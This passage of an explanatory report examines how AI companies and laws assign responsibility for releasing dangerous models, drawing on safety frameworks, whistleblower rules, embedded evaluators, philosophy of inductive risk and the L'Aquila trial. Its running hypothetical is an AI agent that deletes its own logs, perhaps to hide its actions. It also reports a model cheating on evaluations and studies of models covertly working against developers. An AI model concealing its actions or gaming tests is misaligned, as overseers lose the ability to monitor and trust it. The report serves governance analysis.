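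The cases are also hard to count and classify. The testers' unease about GPT-4o could count as one warning or several, and a red-team report with 60 findings could count as one or 60. The Medicare case was more a late disclosure than a neglected warning, and the two sides in the Bard case disagree about what happened. Hindsight biases judgements of the warnings too, since the emails about monitoring would probably look less prescient if nothing had attacked Hugging Face.

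To measure how often warnings are neglected, a company would have to log every warning when someone raises it, along with the evidence, the decision and the reason. Outside assessors could then draw a random sample and judge each response without knowing what happened afterwards. If they judged 6 of 60 warnings neglected, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. The estimate would still exclude warnings that employees never wrote down.

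## Who holds the decision under company policies and law

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a dangerous model, alone or with one colleague. The companies' policies differ more in who advises the executive, who can overrule the decision, and whether directors learn of it in time to object. Laws in Europe and the United States require developers to write down such procedures and follow them, but mostly leave the decision to the company.

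### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, centres on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with its models.

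After approving the report, the executives must promptly send it and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. If the tester in the log-deletion example had commented that two deletions were unexplained, directors could read her comment even if the report listed all three as housekeeping. However, the policy doesn't require the executives to answer her.

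Directors heard about deployment decisions sooner under version 2.2, from May 2025. The same two people decided, but Anthropic promised to share any decision to deploy a model, along with the evidence, with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Directors had no vote, but they had a chance to object before the launch. Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise. Risk reports also no longer accompany each new model, so Anthropic can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require directors to see it first.

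Version 3.4 gives directors more power than before by requiring the board and the Trust to explicitly approve a risk report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A second opinion is valuable here because every company in a race can make the same argument about its rivals. But somebody has to judge whether the argument plays a major role. For example, a report might defend the log-deleting agent mainly on the grounds that there is a second copy of the logs, and add that competitors' agents delete logs more often. The executives could reasonably treat the comparison as a side remark and approve the report themselves.

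The two executives also have fewer fixed rules to follow. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that it had the safeguards a model required, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Version 3.4 requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it made the change because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. GovAI, which researches AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

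### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decision more clearly. Staff compile the test results in one report and describe the safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews both and can ask for more tests, recommend deployment, or recommend stronger safeguards first. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

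The group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice, because the framework allows leadership to decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that the framework doesn't identify the members. Because members depend on leadership for reappointment, they have a reason to be careful about what they object to. This is a weakness in the design, though it doesn't show that any member has held back.

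The board has the strongest check. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left this committee in 2024, so he no longer helps review his own decisions. In October 2025, as part of the agreements that allowed it to restructure, OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. But leadership doesn't need the committee's approval in advance, so the committee has to find out about a problem before it can use this power.

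Whether the Safety Advisory Group would consider the log deletions depends on the model. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It lists "undermining safeguards" only as an area for further research. The deletions would matter most if the model had reached the "High" level in a tracked category and OpenAI argued that it was safe partly because it showed few signs of misaligned behaviour. For a less capable model, OpenAI could handle the same finding in its ordinary launch process.

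OpenAI also handles arguments about competitors differently. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework doesn't require a board vote.

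| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal experts | Staff who compile capability and safeguard reports |
| Who comments | Colleagues, usually outsiders too | Outside experts, if the Safety Advisory Group wants them |
| Who recommends | No separate body | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
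| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | Board |
| Who learns of the decision | Board, Trust, employees and the public, with some redactions | Board committee, employees who ask for a summary, and the public for major deployments |
| When directors learn of it | Promptly after approval | No fixed time |

The table covers only the powers in these policies. Any board can also dismiss its chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one release.

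OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had promised extra care at this level in the 2025 version, and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

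In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and the new framework doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts between 7 October and 9 November.

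OpenAI has, however, described parts of its newer practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. It is vaguer about who has to agree. The company's judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The wording may just be loose, but a final framework should make clear whether the group's review is optional.

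### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the ratings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response. An outsider can't tell from this which council would decide on a particular model, or who would be accountable for a bad decision.

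Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive assessments of the model before and after mitigations, along with a written recommendation. The recommendation must contain an argument that the mitigations have brought the risk down to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An executive considering the log-deleting agent would therefore receive a written case for releasing it. Allowing delegates makes responsibility harder to trace, though, because an executive could pass the decision down to someone much closer to the product.

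*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve company policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria for decision-making include whether each major risk has an owner, whether managers have a dedicated risk committee, and whether the company has set rules for go/no-go decisions and for escalating incidents. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices already in use.

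These are ratings of documents, so a company can score badly despite having a good private procedure, or score well while ignoring its published one. The ratings also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so they don't show whether raters would prefer the new division of powers. They are most useful for finding gaps, such as a policy that describes how to assess a risk but leaves out who can accept it.

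### What the law requires of the decision-maker

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The Code suggests a board committee for oversight and senior executives for managing the risks. Someone such as a chief risk officer can do the monitoring, provided that person doesn't also run research or product development. That condition would keep the manager responsible for launching the log-deleting agent from also supervising the assessment of its risks.

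The Code also requires written reasons. A signatory must set out in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and can go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable by those criteria. It must then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company made the decision and whether outsiders had any input. If Microsoft or OpenAI defended the release of a log-deleting agent by citing the second copy of the logs, it should therefore state that this argument fails for customers who turn that copy off.

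The company makes the first judgement about its own risks. But the European Commission can demand information, require the company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, so little is known yet about how strictly it will examine a company's reasons.

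California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify who must decide, and no state official has to approve the decision. Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their published framework or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

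It matters which document contains a promise, because a company may be able to drop a voluntary one, such as telling directors before a launch, without breaching the document it wrote for regulators. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

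SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Three deleted log files probably wouldn't qualify, because the tester's evidence doesn't establish deception and nothing in the example suggests a catastrophe. If later transcripts showed that the agent had deleted the logs to hide a break-in, the company would have to decide quickly whether the reporting period had started.

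New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state a direct way to challenge an executive's decision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

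The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could give directors more influence over releases.

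Courts may also review decisions later. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth and rapid development above safety. OpenAI can contest these claims. If the case proceeds, records of who knew what, and when, could matter as much as the test results.

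### What protects the person who warns

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, and at least one of the choices must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic (2026) has added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help someone who isn't sure enough to accuse anybody. OpenAI's framework is less specific. It lets any employee raise concerns through a separate company policy and commits the company to investigating them.

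These channels work best for reporting broken rules. Suppose the tester's objections reached Anthropic's chief executive, who followed every step of the policy and still approved the log-deleting agent. The tester might think the decision was wrong, but she would have no violation to report. Her main protection would be a separate commitment in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That protects her right to criticise the decision, but it doesn't let her disclose confidential test results to support her criticism.

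SB 53 protects some warnings even if the company has broken no rule. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, if she has reasonable cause to believe it exists. She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly.

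SB 53's protection for safety warnings doesn't cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with these risks, outside evaluators, or employees who take their concerns to a reporter. Other California law does protect employees who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The log deletions alone would fall far below that threshold.

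New York's general labour law is broader in that it protects workers in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers contractors as well as employees. Signatories to the Code of Practice are also expected to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks.

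Even with good protection, employees can't be sure how much they may share. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to evaluators. A company could reduce that fear by listing in advance what information its employees may give to which evaluators.

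### What external reviewers can see and stop

External reviewers can help when an employee can't speak freely, but they depend on the access the company gives them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model capable enough to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic.

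In a required review, reviewers see nearly the whole report, redacted only for legal reasons. They can publish their disagreements if they don't reveal confidential information. But the company can act before the review is finished. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The public might read a serious objection 37 days after the directors received the report, when the model may already be in use. Anthropic hopes to eventually complete external reviews before the directors' own review, which would make them much more useful to the people who can still change the decision.

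Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a period, so they can look for evidence that nobody put in a report. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

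Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, whose staff had to approve what METR published. Other evaluators working with Anthropic also have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader who sees the phrase "independent evaluation" should therefore check what the evaluator saw and who controlled publication.

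Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase that gives them much narrower access. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only employees use. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

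Apollo's terms of access can limit what it publishes, even though OpenAI has no veto over its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that managers saw the unexplained log deletions and decided not to investigate. Without a document or a confirmation, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

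Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Her comments appear in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. The company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

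The criticism about Slack matters for understanding how a company makes decisions. Test data can show that a model deleted logs, but staff messages may show who knew and why they launched it anyway. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how it uses test results in release decisions. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't assess whether the decisions were right.

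None of the published terms gives an outside reviewer or embedded evaluator the power to block a release. Either can influence a release by persuading the executive, alerting directors who can intervene, or publishing something that customers and regulators will act on. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an organisation that harshly criticises a company may worry about losing access. A veto would give evaluators more influence, but it would also require them to judge when a model is safe enough, which AISI has declined to do. A smaller change would be to give evaluators' findings to the board before launch and require the chief executive to answer them in writing.

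## How responsibility divides between analyst and decision-maker

Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether anyone can cleanly separate establishing facts from making value judgments. The simplest view of a release decision assigns the first job to analysts and the second to decision-makers. The tester finds out how often the agent deletes its logs, and the executive, who has the final say under company policy, judges how often is too often. This division is appealing because nobody gave the tester authority to decide how much risk customers should bear, and the executive hasn't read the transcripts.

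### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that scientists can't leave values to others. He didn't rely on the familiar points that scientists choose which problems to study and have biases like anyone else, since critics could reply that neither is part of scientific reasoning itself. His argument was about the reasoning:

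1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

We would want far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". An analyst who writes "the agent does not conceal its actions" takes this risk, and would need stronger evidence if the agent will run a hospital's servers than if it will run a hobbyist's website.

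Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists therefore shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the vaccine "safe" or "unsafe" will mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away a usable vaccine. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the probability and let each decide.

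His argument applies well to a system card, which both the hospital and the hobbyist may read. It is weaker for a memo to one executive about one launch, where the analyst knows what the decision is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends working from the decision to the threats that matter, then to the capabilities those threats require, and then to the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. Setting that level involves a value judgement, but the executive can make it before the test.

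Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Either way, an analyst has to stop checking an estimate at some point and send it, and how soon she can reasonably stop depends partly on how much harm an error could do.

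### When "low risk" makes the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release causes a loss of 20 units, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000, and the delay would prevent the harm. Delaying has the lower expected loss when the chance of harm is above 20/1,000, or 2%.

An analyst estimates that the chance of harm is somewhere between 1% and 4%.

| | Expected cost if the chance is 1% | Expected cost if the chance is 4% |
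|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 40 |
| Delay | 20 | 20 |

Releasing is better at 1% and delaying is better at 4%, so the estimate doesn't settle the decision. If the analyst writes "low risk", the executive will probably release the model, whereas "high risk" would probably lead to a delay on the same evidence. Either way, the analyst has made the decision, using a standard the analyst may never have thought about. Even the fixed vocabulary that US intelligence analysts use wouldn't prevent this, because "almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%.

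Reporting the range instead of "low risk" also lets the executive work out how much another test is worth. Suppose 1% and 4% are equally likely to be the true figure. The average is 2.5%, so releasing has an expected loss of 25, and delaying is better because its loss is only 20. If a quick test could reveal the true figure, the executive would release at 1%, for an expected loss of 10, and delay at 4%, for a loss of 20. The average loss would fall from 20 to 15, so the test is worth up to 5 units.

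The costs are value judgements too. The company pays for a delay, but other people may suffer most of the harm. If the executive counts only 100 of the 1,000 units because that is what lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company, the threshold rises to 20/100, or 20%, and even a 4% chance looks acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over judgements about acceptable risk that belong to democratic processes. They are especially concerned about military uses, and they want AI systems to meet the thresholds that society already applies to defence and other safety-critical systems. If they are right, the executive may lack the authority to set these values for everyone else, so it isn't enough for the analyst to leave them to the executive. The analyst can't settle who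 has that authority, but she can state whose losses the 1,000 units include.

### Value choices made during the test

The tester may make value judgements before she has a probability to report. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed how this happens in research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given different doses of a dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so often that they voted, and called a result a "consensus" when at least four agreed.

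A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will report more false tumours, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who counts them all as harmless will miss real tumours, which could expose the public to danger. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally keep this choice from biasing the comparison between groups. It couldn't fully prevent bias here because the livers of rats on higher doses had visible damage, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

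Interpreting the counts also required choosing whether to assume that a safe dose exists. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none, which could mean that small doses are harmless. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

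Douglas claims that when the evidence leaves a choice open, and a mistake could foreseeably hurt people, scientists should consider that harm in making the choice. She does not think values can replace evidence. Wanting dioxins to be harmless is no reason to believe they are.

AI testers face the same kind of choice whenever they score a borderline transcript, as METR did when deciding how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In the log-deletion example, suppose the agent also overwrote old log entries in 8 other runs. Counting only deletions gives 3 of 200 (1.5%), and counting both gives 11 of 200 (5.5%). If the executive's limit is 2%, whether the model passes depends on the tester's definition. She could ask the executive which definition matters, or report both. However, she can't do this for every small choice in a large evaluation, so some of the value judgements will remain hers.

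### Can careful hedging keep values out?

The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in 2013. He argued that scientists have to make arbitrary choices only if they insist on a plain answer to an uncertain question. They can instead give a range, repeat the analysis under several assumptions, or state a conditional, such as "if you accept this error rate, the model passes". If doubt remains, they can weaken the statement until it is as secure as facts policymakers already take for granted, such as the toxicity of plutonium. His main example was the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which matches the form of a statement to the state of knowledge. It tells scientists to report when they understand a process poorly, and to give a full probability distribution only when they have the evidence for one.

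Douglas had replied to this kind of proposal that someone still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answered that some statements are so weak that no one can seriously doubt them. He seems right, but the weakest statements are often useless. "It is possible that the agent conceals its actions" is true of almost any capable agent. To say something an executive can use, an analyst has to accept a higher risk of error, and the evidence alone doesn't determine how much higher.

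The choice of a confidence level shows how this works. The 95% interval for 3 deletions in 200 runs is 0.3% to 4.3%, while the 80% interval is about 0.6% to 3.3%. If the executive's limit is 4%, only the 80% interval rules out a breach. The analyst could report both, as Betz would probably advise, but an executive with ten minutes can't take in every alternative analysis. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by arguing that advisers have to communicate their results in a particular form. A red-team template with only "low", "medium" and "high" is an extreme case, because the tester has to reduce everything she knows to one of three words.

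An analyst who rounds every risk estimate up takes the decision away from the executive just as much as one who writes "low risk". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers using conservative assumptions to deal with uncertainty about how much a model would help an attacker, but warns that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

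Rudner and Douglas have the stronger argument about what analysts actually do, but Jeffrey and Betz give better advice on how to report the result, because hedging leaves most of the large value judgements to someone with the authority to make them. The analyst can then list the few judgements she made that could change the decision, such as how she defined a deletion.

### Whether analysts should recommend

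If analysts can't avoid some value judgements, they might as well say what they think the company should do. The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for expert advisers in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The table applies them to the log-deleting agent.

| Role | What the adviser does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and takes no part in the decision | Posts the deletion rate and the transcripts |
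| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that decision-makers ask | Tells the executive whether retraining lowered the rate |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one course of action | Urges the company to hold the release |
| Honest broker | Sets out and clarifies the available options | Compares release, reduced permissions and delay |

Pielke accepted all four roles as legitimate. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. A tester does this by choosing the words "low risk" because they want the launch to go ahead, or "removes evidence" because they want to stop it. Pielke also thought that a varied group usually makes a better honest broker than one person, who rarely knows all the options.

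In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Martin Carrier (2021) similarly proposes that advisers prepare several policy packages, each serving different social goals, and state those goals as separate premises without committing themselves to any. For the agent, one package might put protecting customers' records first and remove its access to logs, while another might keep the agent fully useful and pay for closer monitoring. But an even-handed list can conceal that the person who knows most about the tests considers one of the options reckless. Apollo, by contrast, made its opinion clear when it advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version of Claude Opus 4.

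The intelligence field has had a related dispute about how closely analysts should work with policymakers. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), Sherman Kent wanted analysts close enough to policymakers to know their needs, but not so close that the analysts lost their objectivity. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall reviewed the book that year and thought Kent kept the two groups too far apart. He wanted analysts to help leaders see which parts of a situation they could influence. Today's US standards draw on both views. Analysts must not shape an assessment to promote a policy, but they should cover factors that affect opportunities for action.

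An analyst needs some contact with the decision-maker to be sure of answering the right question, but with too much contact learns which answers are welcome. Testers inside an AI company start out very close to the decision-maker, because they have the same employer and may own shares whose value depends on the launch. Outside evaluators are more independent but may not know which options the company is considering.

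A tester has good reasons not to recommend a decision. Executives may start to treat her facts as arguments for her side, and she may find it harder to notice evidence against a position she has taken in public. A company can reduce both problems by having one group report the results and another make the recommendation, as OpenAI's 2025 framework does. In a small team, the tester can at least put her recommendation in a separate paragraph and say what would reverse it: "I would hold the release, because we plan to sell to hospitals and an undetected deletion there could be serious. If we sell only to hobbyists first, I would release." The executive can then reject her view of the harm without disputing the deletion rate.

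### Assessing, communicating and deciding at L'Aquila

An Italian manslaughter trial shows what can happen when nobody clearly separates these jobs. In the months before April 2009, frequent small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, and an amateur predictor alarmed residents by claiming to have evidence that a major earthquake was coming. Geologists considered his method unsound. A national commission of experts met on 31 March to assess the evidence and advise the government. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

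A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, recorded a television interview, which the station broadcast after the meeting. In it, he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were releasing energy. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports this and the prosecution's claim that the interview and a press conference after the meeting had reassured the public. According to the prosecution, 29 of the people who died had stayed at home when they would otherwise have gone outside.

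In October 2012, the court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court convicted them of negligently downplaying the risk of an earthquake, though many people abroad took the sentence as punishment for failing to predict one. Physics World quotes the trial judge, Marco Billi, as writing that the seven had taken part in a "media operation" in a "conscious and uncritical" way. Billi attributed the operation to Guido Bertolaso, De Bernardinis's superior. The journalist Julia Rosen reported that a wiretap implicated Bertolaso in calling the meeting to calm the public and in planting the idea that the tremors made the city safer.

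The defence separated the experts' assessment from what officials told the public. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the experts, told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. The defence argued that informing residents was the job of De Bernardinis, the mayor and a regional councillor, who were all at the meeting. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, called this a "discharge of responsibility". He pointed out that none of the experts replied when the meeting's chair asked them about the energy-release idea. Mirtesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, a repost of a Science report, describes this exchange.

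In November 2014, the appeal court cleared the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths, acquitted him for the other 16, and cut his sentence to two years. Angus Mackinnon (2014) reported that the sentence was suspended. In *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, Edwin Cartlidge (2015) reports that the judges called the reasoning behind the experts' convictions "uncertain and fallacious". They blamed De Bernardinis, the official, for the reassurance and judged the experts by the science of the time.

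The courts also disagreed about how to show that words had caused deaths. The trial court used "social representations", a theory of how groups form shared beliefs, while the appeal court relied on generalisations from common experience (Claudio Crispi, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, 2018). According to Blitz Quotidiano, the prosecutor's office at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, argued that De Bernardinis's interview had been reassuring enough to overcome residents' alarm, but accepted that the commission's message had not. The court upheld the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to the Italian geophysics institute INGV. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015). Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate trial in 2016 (ANSA, 2016).

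The final judgments assigned responsibility for the assessment to the experts and for the public message to De Bernardinis, the official who gave it. Deciding what to do was a third job, shared between the civil protection authorities and residents, who had to choose each night whether to sleep indoors. De Bernardinis recorded the interview before the meeting, so the experts' assessment could not have shaped it. An AI company risks the same mistake if it writes its launch announcement before the test results arrive.

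The acquittals don't settle whether the experts should have spoken up when the chair raised the energy-release idea, because a professional can have a duty to correct an error even if nobody can prove in a criminal court that silence caused a death. Still, there are good reasons not to enforce that duty with prison. The seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that fear of prosecution would discourage honest opinions. A reasonable professional rule for AI testers is that a tester who hears an executive tell customers "our tests show no risk" should tell the executive that the tests don't show that.

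### Many hands and the nearest human

The L'Aquila case had seven defendants, and an AI release can involve far more people. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He proposed judging each person by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or pressure excuses them, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better. Saying that somebody else would have done the same thing is also a poor excuse.

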